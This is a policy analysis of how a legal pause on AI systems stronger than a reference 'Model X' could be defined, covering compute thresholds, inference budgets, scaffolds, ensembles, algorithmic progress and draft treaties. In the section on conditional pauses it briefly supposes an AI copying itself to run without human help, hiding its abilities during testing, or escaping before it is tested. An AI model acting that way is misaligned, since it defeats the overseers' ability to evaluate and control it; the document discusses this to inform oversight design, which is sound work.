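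Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. The law would cover models above 10^26 FLOP, and also models above about 10^24 FLOP that have had post-training to make use of long inference. Scaled down to match Model X, the limits would be 10^25 and 10^23. A regulator could apply this rule before anyone runs the model, but Ord concedes that it adds complexity and blurs a clear line. A bigger problem is that reasoning training has become normal, so the lower threshold would apply to most new language models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024. A reporting duty for hundreds of models is a nuisance, but a pause at that level would stop a large part of the industry.

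Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert unusually high inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 for inference, and a developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and raise the training compute by two orders, to 10^26. The error makes little difference to the result because they expect most abilities to level off after inference compute rises by two or three orders.

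The method fits the problem closely, but it would be very hard to enforce. A model's legal status would change from one request to the next, and the right conversion would depend on the request's subject, such as mathematics or poetry. Under a limit of exactly 10^25 FLOP, Model X itself would become illegal whenever someone used much more computation than usual on a request. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor inference across so many models.

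The compute used to run a model is also hard to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses chips that could prove certain computations did not take place, but describes the overall design as early-stage. It also finds no comprehensive framework in the existing literature for governing inference compute.

More recent proposals put duties on the companies that run models. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, would require three things of providers:

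- They would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can select for a single call.
- They would run tests for dangerous capabilities at that budget.
- They would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, for auditors to inspect.

None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, and the EU could add it to the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. According to Ord, that code already requires developers to account for inference compute. The phrase "a single call" is the weak point. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task, so a ceiling on each call does not limit the total compute.

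*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. Ansari warns that these count as ready only if the provider cooperates and users have low to medium skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and a user who can fine-tune a model can remove any restrictions built into it.

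For a capability-relative pause, the most useful of these measures is testing at the largest computation budget the provider sells, because it covers what the provider knowingly offers and doesn't restrict ordinary use. Limiting each customer's total use would help against repeated attempts, but it would also constrain honest customers with large workloads. Neither measure works once the parameters are public, so a regulator would have to test an open model with a very large budget before its release and leave a margin for better methods that people might discover later.

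## Tools, scaffolds and groups of models

Besides giving an unchanged model a larger computation budget, a developer can build a system around it. A model is a set of parameters and the code that runs them. A system is everything that works together on a task, which may include several models, the tools they can call, their stored notes and the scaffold that connects them. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop "training" certain "AI systems", but developers train models and build systems from them. A pause that covers only models would let anyone build anything around Model X, while a pause on systems would also apply to programmers who have never trained a model.

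### How a scaffold adds ability

On its own, a language model takes in one piece of text and produces another. That is enough for a question with a short answer, but not for a task that has many parts or needs trial and error. A scaffold fills the gap with a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model the goal, a list of tools and the notes from earlier steps.
2. The model writes its next step, such as a web search or a few lines of code.
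3. The scaffold carries out that step and adds the result to the notes.
4. The model reads the result and chooses another step, until the task is finished.

A scaffold does not change the model's parameters. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, had GPT-4 break a goal into subtasks, rank them, store them in memory and work through them in a loop. It was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. A team of agents runs many of these loops at once.

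### Davidson and colleagues' survey

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of how much such additions improve a model. They sorted enhancements into five kinds (tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning) and analyzed fourteen examples. One was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was above 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool but showed no significant gain on translation.

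| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Further training, as a share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Above 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
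| LATS (an agent scaffold) | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

A ban on training would not cover the two enhancements that require no training. The other three would fit easily within an exemption for further training of up to 1%.

Without any further training, GPT-3.5 inside the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 given an ordinary prompt on programming problems, although GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much training compute. LATS treats a problem as a tree of possible attempts. At each level it has the model write five candidates, tests the code, and asks the model to reflect on what went wrong. With up to eight levels and two calls to the model per candidate, LATS makes at most 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls per problem.

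Some figures in the table are less reliable than others. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so compute is not the only difference between them. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they re-estimated it with newer models. They also suspect that combined enhancements yield less than the product of their separate gains, so a ninefold and a tenfold gain would together give less than a 90-fold gain, but they lacked the data to check.

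The measure cannot be applied to many agents. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. Given an instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the agent could look up a method, write code for the equipment and correct its own errors. No amount of pre-training would let a model do that without the equipment, so there is no larger bare model to compare the agent with. A regulator who tested only bare models would score Model X and every successor at zero on this task.

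### One model, two scores

Newer measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from the organization behind the test.

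ARC Prize had published a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups, which used the same model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
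|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Better memory made the runs more efficient as well as more successful. Across the games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. So a rule based on inference compute would miss this improvement, or even count it as a reduction in risk.

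Changing the setup around GPT-6 Astra added 37.2 points, about five times the 7.6 points gained by moving to GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup. The effect is probably unusually large here, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning during a long game has to redo it. Scaffolds can also be useless. For example, ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in its 2026 competition had its best run with all its scaffolding switched off. But the general trend has been toward more scaffolding. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the "refinement loop", a program that improves the solution to each task over repeated rounds, the defining theme of 2025.

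Scores from different setups are easy to compare by mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. News reports compared that figure with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard setup. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. A regulator who made the same mistake could rank GPT-6.2 Astra, at 70.3%, below its predecessor, at 99.9%.

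OpenAI argued in August that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes the comparison fair, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's view is better for research on models, but OpenAI's is more relevant to a pause, because people who want to cause harm will use the setup that works best. A regulator should therefore test Model X and the model being compared with it in the best setup available for each.

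Deciding where the model ends and the software begins is also getting harder. In a further test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", although in this case the model wrote the tools itself.

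### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reports that the company used thousands of agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number as 10,000 and the time as 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

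The example does not show how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model they ran on. A weak model would probably have failed however many copies OpenAI used. But if the model OpenAI used had been Model X, a ban on training anything more powerful would have allowed the whole project. A government might not object to work on a mathematical problem, but the same setup could search thousands of computer networks for weaknesses.

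### When three weaker models beat a stronger one

The members of a group need not be copies of one model. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, most simply by majority vote. Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

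The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, or 83.7% with five such models. Voting helps only if the members are right more often than not. With three models that are each right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. If all three models fail on the same questions, the vote scores 70%, the same as any one of them. If every error is instead shared by exactly two of the three, the vote scores only 55%, worse than a single model. Real models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's answers, so their errors overlap and an ensemble usually gains less than the formula suggests.

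Suppose Model X scores 75% on the same questions. Models A, B and C each score 70%, and each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half as much as X. All three are legal under a capability-relative pause, and their developers may be three companies with no contact with each other. A fourth company combines their answers with a voting program and gets 78.4%, which makes the combined system more powerful than X even though nobody has trained a model that is.

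Adding up the training compute would put the combination at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, over the limit. By the same count, an office worker who asked three chatbots a question and went with the majority would also exceed it. A better test would compare the combination with a majority vote over three answers from X. If X's errors were independent, voting would raise its score to 84.4%. In practice a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, and A, B and C might still win because they fail on different questions.

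Models can also contribute different skills instead of voting. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be. Comparing each model with X separately would miss this danger.

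### Laws on combinations and whole systems

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 partly covered combinations. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, its category of "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". In a pause built on that clause, Model X inside a scaffold would count as a derivative of X. But if A, B and C were each below the threshold, the clause wouldn't cover a combination of them, because a derivative must come from a covered model. The clause also has no test of power, so it would treat adding LATS the same as adding a spelling checker. Pistillo and Villalobos leave scaffolds to further research, and their proposed fixes for compute thresholds don't address them.

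The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some, such as those that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and regulates others as "high-risk". The system rules would cover our voting program if somebody used it for a regulated purpose, but they depend on what a system does, not on whether it is more powerful than another.

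The main definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead covered a model that performs well at dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. This suits scaffolds well because it judges a model partly by what others could make of it. The weakness is the word "easily", because a modification that is hard at first can become easy later. A research team might spend a year inventing a scaffold that everyone else can then download in an afternoon.

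### The burden on ordinary software developers

A pause that forbade anyone to build a system more powerful than Model X would put ordinary software developers under suspicion. A programmer who connects X to a dentist's appointment book has built a system that can do something X alone cannot. Taken literally, the rule would ban this system. Even under a lenient reading, the programmer would have to prove that it is not too powerful.

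Ball and Ramakrishnan use a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far a broad rule can reach. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. They argue that it defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media. By their own account, the bill exempted small businesses as users of AI, but larger employers would still have faced this problem.

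One reply is to compare systems only on dangerous abilities, so an ability like booking appointments wouldn't count. In principle, that would exempt most products, though small firms would still need a way to know theirs were exempt without paying for tests.

Another option is to put the duty on whoever supplies the model. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and applying precautions before the model reaches a dangerous level. In 2023 Anthropic left such a margin by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. Suppliers can also monitor how customers use a model and restrict features or the rate of requests. Putting the duty on suppliers takes the burden off the dentist's programmer. It works less well for A, B and C, because each supplier sees only its own third of the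 system, and it fails for models that people run on their own machines.

### Regulating companies instead

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of trying to define which models or systems are dangerous. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks rather than drugmakers. Regulators can approve each drug because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

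A model-based law has to say when fine-tuning, combining or scaffolding existing models produces a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company could instead have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies. It could also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. That would probably include a decision to run a project with 10,000 agents. The dentist's programmer would have no duties.

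Companies might split themselves up to keep each part below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that such tricks would be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for risks from systems behind the frontier, including dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. That is a serious gap for a pause, because a start-up could combine A, B and C for far less than $1 billion.

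Their proposal also settles only which companies a rule would cover. A pause would still need to define what those companies must stop doing, and "building systems more powerful than Model X" would bring back the problem of comparison. The task would be more manageable, though, with five to ten American companies to supervise instead of everyone who writes software. The most sensible version would require those companies to test their models in strong scaffolds and in combination with one another, and would apply the limit to the systems they run themselves. Small developers could still build on what is already available, and some would occasionally build something better than X.

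## What such a pause stops by mistake, and what it leaves running

Even if every developer obeyed a ban on systems more powerful than Model X and nobody looked for loopholes, the ban would stop some useful work and let some risky work continue. Most of these problems have at least a partial remedy, and some matter only if the pause is long.

### Catching up with Model X

The ban stops X's developer and any rival already level with it, but everyone else can keep training until they reach X. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that even developers without access to the newest chips would be only two to three years behind the leaders, provided better training methods stayed widely available. A long pause could leave a dozen companies at the limit instead of one.

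The newcomers may be less careful than the leader. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, notes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the companies catching up might not share their concern. The group answers that its pause would have no fixed end date and would last until developers could prove that AI is safe, so the newcomers could not go on to build unsafe systems afterwards. But in the years before the pause ended, inspectors would still have to watch many companies that were each one training run away from breaking the rule.

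The same problem arises between countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's overview of the 2023 debate, imagines the West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind. In that case, the right pause would last just under two years, because a longer one would give up the West's lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration as saying "We can't pause", on the grounds that China won't.

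An international ban would let Chinese companies reach X but not pass it, which is partly why PauseAI wants a treaty. Governments could also freeze every company at its current level, but that would give X's developer a legal monopoly on the best model. For a pause of a few months, letting others catch up seems less harmful, since a second model like X adds little danger if anyone can already buy the first.

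### Safer successors to Model X

Suppose Model X helps with 5% of the dangerous requests it receives, and its developer has a successor that would help with 0.5%. The pause would block the successor because it scores 61 on the regulator's index and Model X scores 60. If people make a million such requests a year, keeping them on Model X means 45,000 more harmful answers.

Safety training can also raise a model's scores, since a model that invents fewer facts will probably get more exam questions right. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would ideally like a worldwide pause that let researchers keep working on specific improvements, such as resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). He doubted that any policy could separate this work perfectly from general improvement.

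PauseAI would let an authority approve particular training runs, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems whose safety they could assure. This could work for a successor that differs little from X, but it is nearly circular for a much larger model, because researchers may need to train the model to find out whether it is safe.

A small margin would be simpler. The regulator could allow a successor to score up to two points above X if independent tests showed a large fall in harmful behavior. Developers would have a reason to present ordinary improvements as safety work, but they could gain at most two points that way if the regulator compared every successor with X itself.

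### Medical, driving and other narrow systems

PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which it defined as any model that had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It said it was not targeting narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but it chose not to define "narrow" or "general".

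PauseAI had two reasons. The first, given in another version of its page on how a pause might go wrong, was that companies would have strong incentives to stretch the definition of "narrow". The second was that a powerful narrow model may pick up wider abilities. ChatGPT, for example, had to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well. PauseAI imagines an image generator that produces pictures of working code, or a video model that makes a film of an AI planning a successful takeover. It expected virtually all narrow models to fall outside its limits because they tend to be small.

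A small tumor detector stays below the limits on parameters and compute, but it's unclear whether its capabilities exceed GPT-4's, because it may be better at reading scans and useless at everything else. A large enough driving model could also exceed the compute limit, as the weather-forecasting model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would.

Exempting all narrow models would leave some dangerous ones running. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2023 that researchers had already shown that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a long moratorium would probably still allow narrow AI for biology and medicine, the field those researchers worked in. An exemption would therefore need a check for dangerous uses.

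By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had stopped using GPT-4 as the reference. Its capability condition now applied to models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored roughly the same. The new condition excludes tumor detectors, which can't take a written exam, without anyone having to define "narrow", but it also excludes a model that can only design chemical weapons.

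### How the reference model ages

Training methods improve, so the compute needed to match Model X falls every year:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Here C₀ is the compute used to train X, r is the factor by which the compute needed to match X falls each year, and t is the number of years. If C₀ is 10^25 FLOP and r is 3, matching X after four years takes 10^25 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The threefold rate is the standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), and covers only pre-training and models up to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used newer models and included gains from post-training. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The training compute needed to reach a given score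 fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold on a weighted average. At roughly GPT-4's level, it fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025.

This method suits a pause because it measures how quickly other developers can reproduce a fixed level of ability, including by training on the outputs of existing models. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an estimate of about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

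The table shows what these rates would mean for Model X, assuming that training costs $10 million per 10^25 FLOP throughout.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Compute to match X after four years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | $625,000 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | $120,000 |
| 8.6-fold | Scher, at GPT-4's level | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,800 |
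| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall guess | 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP | $60 |

The last three rows imply less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, so those rates probably can't last for four years. They may also be overestimates. Critics of Scher's analysis pointed out that developers increasingly train models with benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models do more of their computation at inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the falling price of running models, still put the improvement from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

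A pause might itself slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older one. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the biggest improvements help mainly in larger runs, a limit on run size would also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the progress. Developers could keep improving their data during a pause, and could use Model X to write some of it.

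Even if the number of chips needed to match X fell only threefold each year, a violation would become much easier to hide. If training X took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, matching it would take about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. Far more people could then break a ban on anything more capable than X, even though the ban's limit hadn't changed.

A fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, would become more lenient over time. After four years, it would allow a model that would take 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government would have to keep lowering such a cap, and that small, unmonitored groups of chips would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. A lower cap would also catch more harmless models. At 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, it would forbid many specialized systems that are far less capable than X.

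The main remedy is to slow the research. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would stop a lot of ordinary science. A six-month pause could do without them, because the compute needed to match X would fall by a factor of only 1.7 in that time if it falls threefold a year, or 3.2 if it falls tenfold a year.

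### Conditional and unconditional pauses

Model X may also be the wrong place to stop. GPT-4's lead over its rivals in 2023 was weak evidence of how dangerous the next model would be. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, held a week of debate on pausing later that year, and where to stop was one of the main disagreements.

Some participants preferred a conditional pause. Developers would continue until tests showed that an AI had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and running without human help. They would then stop until they could show that the risk was under control. Supporters argued that researchers would have more capable models to study by then, and that clearer evidence of danger might sustain a longer pause. They also expected much wider agreement, because few people object to the principle of not building very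 dangerous systems.

Karnofsky made a similar case for responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stop if their models become dangerous before the right protections are in place. He would have paused immediately if everyone had shared his views, but thought that people who disagreed about the risks could still agree on conditions for stopping. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

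He worried that a badly designed pause would restrict large training runs but not better algorithms, post-training or chip production, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. Even so, he thought a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, if it had broad public support. But he expected more harm than good from an executive order that was patchily enforced and that the next president might cancel.

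Defenders of an immediate pause replied that the burden should be to prove safety rather than danger, and that nobody could show that systems stronger than GPT-4 would be safe. Some thought that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate them in advance. A conditional pause depends on recognizing such a threshold in time. It fails if the model hides its abilities during testing or escapes before anyone tests it. Supporters of conditional pauses answered that regulators could set the trigger well below the point of danger, but regulators would still need a rough idea of where the danger begins.

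Experience since then supports the conditional side on GPT-4. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capabilities index in September 2026, about 40 points above GPT-4, and none of the models in between caused a catastrophe, though luck may be part of the reason. The attack on Hugging Face also showed the weakness of waiting for a warning, because OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development only after it happened, according to Axios.

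### The time needed to catch a violator

A newer argument, from 2026, uses the idea of breakout time to decide how far below the danger the limit should be. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond if Iran broke the agreement. A pause on AI could likewise set its limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The estimate is very uncertain, so aiming for two to three years is a way to be fairly sure of at least one year.

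A higher limit shortens the time available to catch a violator in two ways. The violator needs less progress to reach dangerous AI, and starts with better AI models to help with the research. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 100 on some scale, and a secret project takes 18 months to get from 60 to 80 but only 9 months to get from 80 to 100. A limit at 60 leaves 27 months to catch the project, whereas a limit at 80 leaves 9. If governments need a year to detect a violation and act on it, 80 is too high, even though a model at 80 is harmless in itself.

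This is a serious objection to naming whichever model currently leads. Governments could compensate by limiting chips more tightly, which would slow a secret project. They could also set the limit below the best existing models and order the models above it destroyed. It would be very hard to verify that every copy was gone, because the parameters of the top open models, as Barnett notes, take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The breakout calculation also relies on the level at which danger begins and the speed of a secret project, and nobody knows either number well.

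### What a named model does well

A pause at a named model needs neither of those numbers. People who worry about biological weapons, unemployment or extinction can all accept the same limit without agreeing on which danger matters most. They also have some idea of what they are accepting, because millions of people may have used Model X by then, while nobody outside its developer has used its successor.

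"Nothing stronger than GPT-4" is also easier to explain to the public than a conditional pause, which needs a list of abilities, a test for each and a pass mark. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause, but support for a pause in general doesn't show that people would accept a particular limit.

A government could also announce a limit based on a named model today, whereas experts might need months or years to agree on tests for dangerous abilities. This kind of limit is therefore most useful in an emergency, as a temporary measure while experts work on a better one.

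## Limits on training compute

A government could ban any training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations, such as 10^25 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute suggested such a limit in 2023 as a stand-in for "more powerful than GPT-4". If the limit is itself the rule, new systems don't have to be compared with Model X, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give skill in coding relative to skill in biology.

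### The case for counting operations

The main defense of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight. MIRI gives much the same reasons for using it in a proposed ban.

The biggest advantage of a compute limit for a pause is that a regulator can refuse permission before a dangerous model exists. A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training data in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training begins. Compute also roughly tracks capability, and more compute costs more, so a high threshold exempts most small developers.

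Outsiders can check compute too. The total for a training run is:

FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilization × time

An Nvidia H100 can carry out 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, 10,000 of them would need about 12 days to reach Model X's 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, meaning the chips reach 40% of their top speed in practice, they would need 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can therefore calculate the largest possible training run without reading any code or data.

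Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That is true only if the training method stays the same. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than circumvention, but a pause meant to prevent a dangerous ability fails either way if a model trained below the threshold has that ability.

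The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). By Heim and Koessler's summary, Hooker doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. MIRI cites the paper for three difficulties: better data or algorithms can make a small run outperform a large one, the effect of compute used after pre-training is uncertain, and nobody has settled the rules for counting compute.

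Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudged what thresholds are for. Existing laws mostly use them to decide which models deserve a closer look, not which are safe. This is a good defense of those laws, but not of a cap, which prohibits models based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must take.

### Thresholds in law

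The compute thresholds in law at the end of 2026 trigger duties rather than bans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working example, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
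| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, as amended | Similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training runs, security measures and test results | No longer in force |

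Some laws use conditions besides compute. LexBlog, a legal news site, reported that New York's amendments would replace its original compute-cost test with a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

People already complain that compute thresholds are too high or too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, saying it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the level of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold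 Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

But a threshold of 10^26 may be too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) cites a figure that Anthropic published in December, according to which most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many used considerably less. A reply noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Even so, a cap at California's level would have allowed most of a leading company's models that year without any evasion.

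### MIRI's draft agreement

A proposal by MIRI's Technical Governance Team goes much further than these laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would administer the limits.

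| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs advance approval and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model looked dangerous.

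People could keep using older models, however much compute was used to train them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Model X would stay on sale, but nobody could give it a post-training run larger than 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of its original training compute.

The technical body could also exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. The weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could qualify for this exemption, though its developer would have to persuade both governments not to veto it.

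The draft also restricts research, because better training methods would allow more capable AI under a fixed cap. Article VIII covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they acknowledge that it would be harder to stop a few people working on an entirely new approach with ordinary computers.

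### Why the cap sits below today's frontier

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the compute used to train Model X and about a quarter of that used for DeepSeek-R1. MIRI set the cap this low even though it did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and MIRI would rather stop too early than too late.

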